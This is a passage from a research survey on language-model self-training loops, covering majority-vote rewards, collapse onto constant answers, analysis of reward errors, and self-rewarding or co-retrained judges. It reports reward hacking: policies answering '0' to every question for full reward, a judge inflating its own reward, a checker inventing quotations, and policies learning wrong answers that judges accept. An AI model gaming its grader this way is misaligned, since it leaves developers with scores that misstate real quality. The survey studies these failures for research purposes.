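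Roe and colleagues consider continued DPO the most worrying of their settings because the models still seemed to work. Imitation usually amplified a trait only while making the text incoherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. The DPO models stayed mostly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so results may differ in larger training runs. The team advises developers who repeatedly update a model on user feedback to limit consecutive rounds and track undesirable traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity.

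## Majority vote and confidence as rewards, and which errors add up

Loops that use a majority-vote or confidence reward have no prompted judge that a tidy layout or an invented citation could mislead, but their reward depends entirely on what the policy already tends to write. Some of these loops have nearly matched training with true labels, and others have ended with a model that gives the same answer to every question.

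### Gains without labels

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 maths problems. The team used three training sets and tested the model on separate competition problems.

On two of the training sets, peak accuracy was about the same as with true labels. On the third, DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 competition problems, majority vote reached about 75% of the final performance with true labels. On all three, the peak was roughly double the base model's accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compares results from several papers. In six settings that kept training and test problems separate, majority vote achieved between 55% and 100% of the gain from true labels.

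*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also tested the policy as a prompted judge of its own answers. The table gives average accuracy for four models, each with its own training set.

| Model and test | Before | Self-judge | Majority vote | Self-certainty | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5% | 48.3% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, competition maths | 25.7% | 13.4% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 38.9% |
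| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 13.5% | 10.9% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 48.7% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 53.1% | 56.4% |

Majority vote beat the self-judge every time, and the self-judge left two of the models worse than before training. On arithmetic, however, majority vote achieved less than a third of the possible gain, and the model's chance of finding at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. That was barely above its average accuracy of 57.4%, because the model now gave nearly the same answer on every attempt. Training with true labels instead raised this chance to 95.5%.

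### Collapse into a single answer

When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At the same point, the majority-vote reward jumped and the policy moved rapidly away from the base model. After 1,200 steps, the trained model answered every problem with a string of incoherent text followed by the number 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

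A policy can maximise the majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If all 32 answers are 1, they all match the majority and earn full reward. Identical rewards give every answer an advantage of zero, so the reward does not push the policy back towards its earlier behaviour. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this weakness with a hypothetical model that answers 0 to every maths problem.

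*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model's performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then answered 0. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the correct formula, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward of 1.0. The model could evidently still do the science, and a judge that read the working might have noticed that the final answers didn't match it.

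In the same study, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths-specialised model, improved under majority vote without collapsing. The self-certainty reward led to collapse in every setting, although it did about as well as majority vote in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Earlier training also mattered. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct gained nothing from majority vote, but the base model improved with majority vote once the researchers had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning.

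Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse:

- Stopping early worked well, because accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same step. Setting aside 1% of DAPO with true labels was enough to find that step.
- Taking the majority answers from the base model once, before training, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. A policy that drifts towards a constant answer cannot change these fixed labels.
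- Training only on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The team could select these problems without labels, by how often the model's answers agreed.

Early stopping needs some true labels, so the loop no longer runs entirely on its own judgments. On the easy subset, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left the policy little to learn from, and the team expects that collapse could still occur with longer training.

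The number of problems matters too. When trained on just the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the model settled on one answer for each problem and then stopped changing, with no loss of accuracy. With a large training set, the model keeps earning reward for becoming more consistent on new problems, and giving the same answer to every problem eventually becomes easier to learn than thousands of separate answers.

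### When the model also writes the problems

A loop that generates its own problems can make its labels less reliable. R-Zero's proposer, for example, tends to produce problems that the solver answers inconsistently, and a majority vote is more likely to be wrong on these than on easy ones.

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar loop for three rounds. Llama 3.2 3B started with 500 maths problems, wrote new ones and trained on its own majority answers. For comparison, another copy also wrote its own problems but was prompted to score the answers and was trained by DPO. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

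| Round | Majority vote | Self-judge with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 32.7% |

One round of training with true labels on 7,500 human-written problems gave 49.7%. The majority-vote loop did better by its second round, but it had also trained for longer. Its comparison with the self-judge loop is also confounded, because the two loops used different training algorithms.

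The loop kept a problem only if the share of answers agreeing with the majority fell within a set range. Without this filter, the model learned to exploit the reward. The upper limit removes problems that are too easy and some on which the model is confidently wrong. A model can improve even when most of its majority answers are wrong, so rising accuracy does not show that the remaining labels were mostly correct.

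### One problem with a confident wrong majority

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a problem whose correct answer is 15. Ten of the answers are 12, four are 15 and two are 18. The table compares the GRPO advantages under a majority-vote reward with those from an answer key.

| Answer | Number of samples | Advantage from majority vote | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 10 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
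| 15 (correct) | 4 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 18 (wrong) | 2 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Training on this problem alone would make the correct answer less likely. As the policy moves towards 12, the penalty for any other answer grows. Once 15 of the 16 sampled answers are 12, each of them has an advantage of +0.26, while the remaining answer has −3.87, even if it is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) derives the general pattern, in which the advantages of majority answers shrink towards zero as the majority approaches 100%, while the penalty for other answers grows without limit, which suppresses exploration.

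Tan and colleagues describe the errors in a reward with three measures:

noise = average of |reward − true reward|

coupling = 1 − average of |reward − reward based on the policy's own votes|

skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − (accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Over-reward is the reward that wrong answers receive, and under-reward is the reward that correct answers should have received but didn't. If errors were equally common among correct and wrong answers, the ratio of under-reward to over-reward would equal the ratio of correct to wrong answers, and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means that wrong answers receive too much reward more often than they would if the error rates were equal.

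In the example, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.875. In general, when the majority is wrong, the noise is the majority's share of the votes plus the correct answer's share. The coupling is 1, as it always is when the reward copies the policy's votes.

The skew is 0.4 − 0.33, or about +0.07, which is positive even though the ten over-rewarded answers outnumber the four under-rewarded ones. The measure is more informative when it pools several problems. If the policy also answers a second problem correctly all 16 times, overall accuracy rises to 62.5%. Random errors would then fall on more correct answers than wrong ones, but all the actual errors still come from the first problem, so the pooled skew is 0.4 − 1.67, or about −1.27.

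A softer reward could give each answer its share of the votes instead of 1 or 0. This reduces the noise in the example from 0.875 to about 0.59, but the answer 12 still earns the highest reward and the answer 15 still has a negative advantage. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the softer reward did about as well as majority vote on arithmetic but worse on competition maths, where it scored 27.1% compared with 33.0% for majority vote.

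### Rewarding wrong answers does more harm

To study the three measures separately, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, so the model could not have memorised the answers from the web. They started with true rewards and added errors. They varied the noise by flipping rewards at random, the skew by flipping the rewards for right and wrong answers at different rates, and the coupling by copying the policy's current votes.

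More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. Greater coupling helped on problems where the majority was right and hurt where it was wrong. At the same level of noise, errors that followed the policy's own votes did more damage than errors that didn't, and the model ended up more accurate when more of the errors were under-rewards. An under-reward weakens the push towards a correct answer, while an over-reward also pushes the policy towards a wrong one.

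The team then ran ordinary majority-vote training on arithmetic and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting every under-reward helped about as much as correcting 30% of the over-rewards. This comparison exaggerates the difference in harm because the two kinds of error are not equally common. A wrong majority answer always has at least as many votes as the correct answer, so majority vote produces at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards. The experiment with constant noise is therefore better evidence that over-reward does more harm.

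When the majority answer is wrong and every over-reward is corrected to zero, all the answers to that problem have a reward of zero, and the policy learns nothing from it. The model therefore reached 96.0% by learning only from problems on which its majority was right, without needing the correct answers to the others. Correcting only the under-rewards leaves the wrong majority answer with a reward of 1, so training continues to reinforce it alongside the correct answer.

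### Why scattered errors cancel

The worked example considers one problem in isolation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues that this is misleading because a training step adds up the contributions of many problems and applies the total to weights they all share. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a problem came from that problem's own contribution, and the rest came from the other problems.

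In one batch, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The researchers estimated that a training step based on majority-vote rewards would still raise the expected true reward on 82% of them, because what the model learned from other problems outweighed the wrong label.

To describe the effect of label errors on a whole batch, the researchers split the majority-vote update into two parts:

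majority-vote update = (1 − β) × true-label update + misdirection

The misdirection is at right angles to the true-label update, so it moves the weights in a direction that true labels would not. The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the true-label update missing from the majority-vote update. It acts much like a lower learning rate, slowing learning without changing what the model learns.

Write R for the size of the misdirection relative to the true-label update. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is

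cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

Misdirection depends on how the errors from different problems add up. A hundred steps in random directions take a walker only about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in the same direction take the walker a hundred. The paper's main proposition applies this idea to a batch of B problems, of which a fraction ε have a wrong majority:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

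Here s_e is the typical size of the misdirection from one wrongly labelled problem, and s_g is the typical size of one problem's contribution with true labels. The error coherence ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors from different problems, and ρ_g is the same average for true-label contributions.

If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, no matter how many labels are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R approaches a floor that no batch size can remove:

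floor = ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and true contributions are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02. The table gives R for errors with no shared direction and for errors as coherent as the true contributions.

| Problems in the batch | R with ρ_e = 0 | R with ρ_e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

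### Testing the criterion on real models

The researchers measured these quantities on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A direct comparison of updates would be misleading, because even two true-label updates from separate sets of problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. Most of each problem's contribution is specific to that problem. The team therefore split the problems into halves and estimated the cosine for an unlimited number of problems:

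corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z)

X compares a majority-vote update from one half with a true-label update from the other. Y compares true-label updates from the two halves, and Z compares majority-vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X, Y and Z were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which give a corrected cosine of 0.997. Across the five models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. A true cosine can't exceed 1, so estimates above 1 reflect sampling error. On average, majority vote pushed the models in the same direction as true labels.

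The errors also had almost no shared direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, they were 30 to 60 times less aligned with one another than the true-label contributions were, and about as scattered as the contributions from a random reward.

The main comparison excludes problems on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because true labels provide no training signal there. Majority vote can still reinforce a wrong answer when all 16 are wrong. Including these problems left the corrected cosine statistically indistinguishable from 1, at 0.985, but raised R in the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Majority vote can therefore add much useless movement in a single step, even if its average direction is right.

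The strongest evidence for the criterion comes from deliberately corrupted labels. The researchers flipped a share of the true labels at random, and separately flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The table gives the corrected cosine for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
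| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips didn't change the direction of the update, while the length rule turned it away from the true-label direction and eventually slightly against it. The first result is expected, because if each label has a probability ε of being flipped, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the true-label update. At 30%, the expected update keeps its direction but is only 40% as large. The flips also add random movement, which may explain why Tan and colleagues found that high noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy.

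*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* corrupted labels differently, by replacing the correct answer to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. This fits the criterion, because each wrong answer was specific to one problem. However, Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. In maths, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests it was memorising them. Scattered errors may not cancel if a model sees the same problems often enough to memorise the answers.

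Rewards that favour one kind of answer everywhere did worse than majority vote. The corrected cosine was 0.982 for a learned reward model, 0.969 for self-certainty after adjusting for answer length, and −0.415 for a reward based purely on length. The learned reward model's shortfall was small but statistically clear. Its errors were slightly more coherent than those of the length rule, yet they changed the direction of the update much less. For coherent errors to do much damage, therefore, the shared error must also be large and point away from the true-label update.

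### From one update to a whole training run

These measurements describe single updates. To measure the effect of many updates, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with each reward. The table shows accuracy gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Measure | Majority-vote reward | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Most common of 64 answers | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

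Majority vote produced most of the gain in the accuracy of single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the model's most common answer. Much of its benefit was therefore sharpening, which means the model gave its existing most common answer more often. But on the hardest problems, which the model had not trained on, its most common answer changed from wrong to right on 13 of 66 problems and from right to wrong on 3 of 68. Sharpening alone would not correct a wrong majority, so the model must have learned something from other problems.

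It did so even though the majority answer was right on only about a third of the training problems. The loop's own reward also didn't measure progress accurately. The gap between majority-vote reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run with true labels.

Training on true labels can still end ahead, even though the update directions match, because small errors may accumulate from step to step. Over nine steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.40 for true-label updates and 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly close the gap with true labels, which is consistent with the remaining error building up over steps rather than coming from too few problems per batch.

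The experiment was also short, with 26 batches of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems in total. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the shorter run may have ended before a collapse could begin. This comparison is rough because the two runs used different models and batch sizes. However, the randomness of the majority-vote model's output rose sharply after step 15, and Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model also produced highly random text.

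Scattered errors can become shared when the policy collapses onto one answer. At first, the wrong majority might be 12 on one problem and 7 on another, and the errors have little in common. If the policy starts to favour 0 on many problems, 0 becomes the majority answer more often, and the vote then rewards answering 0 on all those problems. A larger batch no longer helps, because it contains more examples of the same error.

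The two accounts can both be right. Tan and colleagues describe what happens when the reward follows the policy's mistakes, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* shows that those mistakes can cancel as long as they differ from problem to problem. The task may also matter. Arithmetic relies on a few procedures, so one faulty procedure could cause the same error on many problems. That might explain why majority vote achieved so little of the possible gain in arithmetic, though neither team tested this explanation.

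The studies also differ on whether to update the labels during training. At step 20, majority answers from the frozen base model were almost as accurate as those from the current policy, but produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current policy's answers. Yet frozen labels, which don't change if the policy converges on wrong answers, prevented collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

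### Which judge biases add up

The same criterion applies to a prompted judge. A judge that makes random mistakes on 30% of answers may be a better source of rewards than one that is wrong on only 10% but consistently favours short answers. In the tests with corrupted labels, the corrected cosine was 1.04 for random errors and 0.77 for errors that favoured short answers.

Preferences for style and length are shared errors in this sense. This could explain why, in Yue and Vance's experiments, a grader's preference for long answers carried over to new questions but individual wrong answers mostly did not.

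Some biases affect only one category, as with the strict judge that taught a model to refuse questions about former capitals. The errors they cause cancel out poorly within that category, even if they have little effect on a varied batch. A developer with a sample of labelled answers could look for shared errors by checking whether length, format or topic predicts the judge's mistakes.

One such check before training isn't enough. A judge may overrate invented citations, but this causes few errors if the policy rarely invents them. Once training has rewarded a few, the policy can add them to every answer, and the judge then makes the same mistake on all of them.

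## Judges that are retrained together with the model they grade

A policy can learn to exploit the errors of a fixed judge, and a fixed judge also goes out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained for grading graded answers from newer, stronger models poorly unless their training included such answers. Retraining the judge as the policy improves could solve both problems, but the policy is then trained against a standard that keeps changing. Each new judge also learns from answers and verdicts that the loop produced, so its errors can grow from round to round. This may lead to judge drift, in which the judge's verdicts agree less with true quality as the loop retrains it.

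When a model grades its own answers, training it to answer also changes how it grades, even if nobody intends this, because both roles use the same weights.

### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model that followed instructions better would also judge better, and so produce better training data for the next round. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The judging examples were model-written evaluations whose scores matched human rankings. They then ran two rounds of DPO on answers the model had graded itself. They measured the model's judging by its agreement with human rankings, and its answers by their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's, with GPT-4 as the judge.

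| Stage | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1% | not reported |
| Judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| First self-graded round | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| Second self-graded round | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Most of the improvement in judging came from the examples filtered by human rankings. The self-graded rounds added 3 points, which could be chance on an evaluation set of 541 examples. Those rounds contained no new examples of judging, so any real gain must have been a side effect of better instruction following, as the team suggests.

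The win rate is also hard to interpret, because the answers more than doubled in length over the two self-graded rounds and GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers. But when the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, they found the same order of improvement. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the self-graded rounds, and Zhang and colleagues cite poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of self-rewarding methods.

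In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the judging skill directly by giving the model a third role, meta-judge, in addition to answering and judging. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer eleven times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgments in pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the winning judgment over the losing one. To keep answers from growing longer, they chose the shortest answer among those scoring near the top.

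| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% |

GPT-4 again judged which responses won. A comparison run without the meta-judge reached a 35.5% win rate, so training the judge accounts for about 4 of the 14 points gained. The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round, then fell back to its starting level by the end.

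The meta-judge had become biased toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The team therefore trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the third, the model was trained only on answers, but this still changed the weights it shares with the judge, and the judge's agreement with people fell by 3 points. The team attributes this drop to the model's answers having become less like the human-written ones in the test.

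### A world with 4,096 possible outputs

In experiments with language models, researchers can only estimate the true quality of an output. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a setting small enough to measure it exactly. Every output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are separate small neural networks, and the judge is partly accurate at the start.

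With P(y) as the probability that the policy produces output y, q(y) as its true quality and J(y) as the judge's score, Sarr can compute two averages over all 4,096 outputs:

true quality = Σ P(y) q(y)

perceived quality = Σ P(y) J(y)

Only the second is available to the loop. Two further measures help explain the difference. Alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs.

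In the baseline, the judge keeps learning from the policy's outputs. True quality rose sharply in the first round and then barely improved, while perceived quality rose until the end. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. P(y) hardly changed after that, so the continued rise in perceived quality must have come almost entirely from the judge giving higher scores to the same output.

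The table gives averages at the end of training.

| Judge | True quality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained continually (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a small correction from true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Direct access to true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

A frozen judge's alignment can't change, so the baseline judge also began at roughly 0.72. Judge drift alone does not explain why quality stalled, because the frozen judge kept its alignment and left the policy with more variety, yet produced almost the same quality as the baseline. Sarr suggests that a judge has to adapt somewhat, but more slowly than the policy. Some robotics systems follow a similar schedule. According to the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), they freeze a copy of the evaluator, rescore the stored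 data with it, update the policy, and only then refresh the evaluator.

The gain from slower updates may be smaller than it appears. One of the five baseline runs ended with a much worse output than the others, which lowered the average. Averaging several judges prevented that bad run and raised mean quality to 1.75, but it did not improve the better runs. About half of the improvement from 1.59 to 1.91 could therefore come from avoiding bad runs. The table also reports each remedy at the best of several settings, which a developer could not identify without knowing the true quality.

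One author ran this experiment on tiny networks, with no language and an invented quality function. It shows that a loop can stall while its own score rises, even in a very simple system, but the best update schedule for a language model could be quite different.

### Comparing successive judges

A loop without labels can still check whether this round's judge agrees with the last round's. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used disagreement between the two as a sign that the training labels were unreliable. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models used, graded answers poorly when prompted to judge, so the team instead scored each answer by its DPO log ratio, with the original model as the reference.

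In each round, the current and previous models both rank five answers to every prompt. The method then calculates Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, and converts it into a consistency rate C:

τ = (pairs ranked alike − pairs ranked differently) / all pairs

C = (τ + 1) / 2

Five answers form ten pairs. If the two models rank eight pairs alike and two differently, τ is 0.6 and C is 0.8. Training then uses a weighted sum:

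loss = C × DPO loss + (1 − C) × DPO loss with the labels swapped

When C is 0.8, training treats each label as if it had an 80% chance of being right. C is an average over all the prompts, so when the two models often disagree, the method reduces confidence in every label, not just the labels of doubtful pairs.

The next table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers, so no outside judge was involved.

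| Self-graded round | Self-rewarding alone | With the consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

A simpler penalty on how much the model changed gave 81.8% after two rounds, and a fixed value of C, chosen by search, gave 81.3%. Measuring consistency therefore helped more than lowering confidence by a constant amount.

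With the weaker Llama 2, the method mainly prevented a loss of accuracy. Over two rounds, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% with self-rewarding alone, but rose to 50.5% with the consistency rate. An external reward model, with the help of the benchmarks' labels, raised it to 59.4%.

Successive judges can also agree on a wrong ranking, so a high consistency rate does not show that they are accurate. By the second round, successive Llama 3 judges ranked 92% of pairs the same way, but their reported ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the current judge would be wrong on at least 30% of them and would disagree with its predecessor on only 8%, so both judges would be wrong on at least 22%.

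### A checker for the judge

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies retraining a judge with no answering policy in the loop. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion, and gives a verdict on whether the answer meets it. A copy of the same model, the checker, grades the judge's reasoning. That grade is the judge's only reward, and the checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

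In the first version, the checker also replied yes or no to each criterion. The judge's reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 between steps 10 and 100, while its accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made the word "yes" more likely in both roles, so the judge raised its own reward. When the checker instead gave a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 72% to 79%.

Even this version eventually deteriorated, so the team needed to know when to stop. They monitored 100 prompts with human-checked labels, which they never used as a reward, and combined two measures:

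validity = [judge accuracy + 2 × (1 − checker error)] / 3

Checker error is one quarter of the average difference between the checker's score and the score that the labels imply. It counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, each of which may be wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, validity peaked around step 130 of 200.

| Measure | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
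| Judge accuracy, monitored criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker scores exactly right | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Judge accuracy, all criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Judge accuracy, medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A developer who watched only the first row would have continued training too long. Accuracy on the monitored criteria peaked at step 180, but by then the judge was better than at the start on only two of four outside benchmarks, down from all four at step 130.

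The evidence for this particular index is weaker than the evidence for stopping early. Validity at step 200, calculated from the reported figures, is about 0.70. That is within the 95% interval for step 130 (0.685 to 0.797), although a direct comparison on the same prompts could detect a smaller difference. On a Gemma model, accuracy alone gave the same stopping point as the index.

The team also replaced the checker with other sources of reward. The table shows results at each run's selected checkpoint.

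| Source of reward | Monitored criteria | Medical answers | Choosing between two answers | Summaries (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker updated with the judge | 73.7% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.441 |
| Frozen copy of the original model | 62.7% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.442 |
| Separate 27B model | 73.1% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 0.471 |
| Majority of the judge's own verdicts | 65.3% | 82.5% | 73.1% | 0.447 |

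Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge and checker should improve together. The updated checker clearly beat the frozen one on the monitored criteria, but the separate 27B model did better than the updated checker in two of the four columns and gave steadier results. By the end of training, the correlation on summaries had fallen only to 0.459 with the 27B model, compared with 0.345 with the updated checker. However, with the 27B model, the judge ended up worse on medical answers than before training.

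The improved judge was useful for training another model, Qwen3.6-27B. DPO on pairs labelled by the improved judge raised that model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 80.9% to 81.5%, while pairs labelled by the original judge lowered it to 79.0%. The experiment was a single round with the judge held fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if the two models kept retraining each other.

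### Can a judge certify its successor?

An old judge can test whether a new one agrees with it, but not which of them is better. Suppose both accept or reject the same answers. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right. Write d for the share of answers on which they disagree, and s for the share of those disagreements in which the new judge is right. Then

new accuracy − old accuracy = d(2s − 1)

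A training loop can measure how often a retrained judge disagrees with the previous one without any labels, but it needs labels to measure whether the new verdicts are more accurate. If the two judges disagree on 8% of items, the new judge's accuracy may be anywhere from 8 points higher to 8 points lower. Keeping the disagreement rate low limits the damage in one round, but small losses in accuracy can still add up over many rounds.

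Having the same model review the judgments does not solve the problem, because the reviewer drifts too. The meta-judge came to prefer high scores almost without exception. Liu and colleagues found that late in training, their checker gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify them. None of these methods has shown that a judge can certify its successor from inside the loop, and all of them used outside information:

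| Method | What came from outside |
|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human-written answers, judging examples filtered by human rankings, and Claude 2's verdicts for early stopping |
| Wu and colleagues | Judging examples from the same source, and a length rule adjusted by hand |
| Sarr, slower updates with correction | True quality labels for a small held-out sample |
| Wang, He and colleagues | About 3,400 human-annotated examples before the first self-graded round |
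| Liu and colleagues | Written criteria, answers from 16 models, and human-checked labels for 100 prompts |

Other designs restrict what the loop can change. *JET* (2026) improves a judge on labelled examples, selects a version using separate examples and freezes it before applying it to new tasks. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the judge, but trains another model to write the judge's criteria. *J-Zero* (2026) does retrain its judge, on labels that must not depend on the judge's own scores. This stops the judge from relearning its own mistakes, though labels from elsewhere in the loop can also be wrong.

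Retraining looks more promising when the judge learns from real outcomes or from people. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes RLER, a robotics system that retrains its reward model on the robot's own attempts at a task. Over two rounds, success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, 8 to 12 points more than with a fixed reward model. In VeriFine, a system for reasoning about driving, an agent revises the judge's criteria when the policy stops improving and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy's reasoning score rose from 68 to 83.

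Comparing an old judge with a new one takes fewer human labels if people label only answers on which the two disagree. In the example above, these are 8% of the answers, and they contain all the information about which judge is more accurate, so labelling a sample of them is enough to estimate s. The sample would not show how accurate either judge is, because it would leave out the answers that both judges get wrong.

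## Making the judge's verdict independent of the answer it grades

Labelled answers can show which of two judges is better, but a loop would need fewer labelled answers if its judge were harder to fool. Developers can prompt the judge to work more carefully, use a larger judge or one from another model family, or require several judges to agree. Zhou tested all of these methods on wrong answers that Qwen3 4B had learned to write for school maths problems. The model's own judge accepted about 90% of them.

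### Remedies that failed

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's prompt. Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Qwen3 14B, a judge more than three times as large, accepted 77%. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced the policy's own judge during training, the judge–truth gap still reached 40 points.

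Zhou then formed a panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% after the most favourable of three training runs. The average after training was 65% across the three runs.

The panel's 55% was barely below the 57% that Llama accepted alone, so the other two judges added almost nothing. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted

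0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47%

The panel therefore failed mostly because each judge was easy to fool, and shared errors added 8 points. Shared errors mattered more in a test on programs, where a panel of three accepted 16% of the wrong ones, compared with 7% for independent judges.

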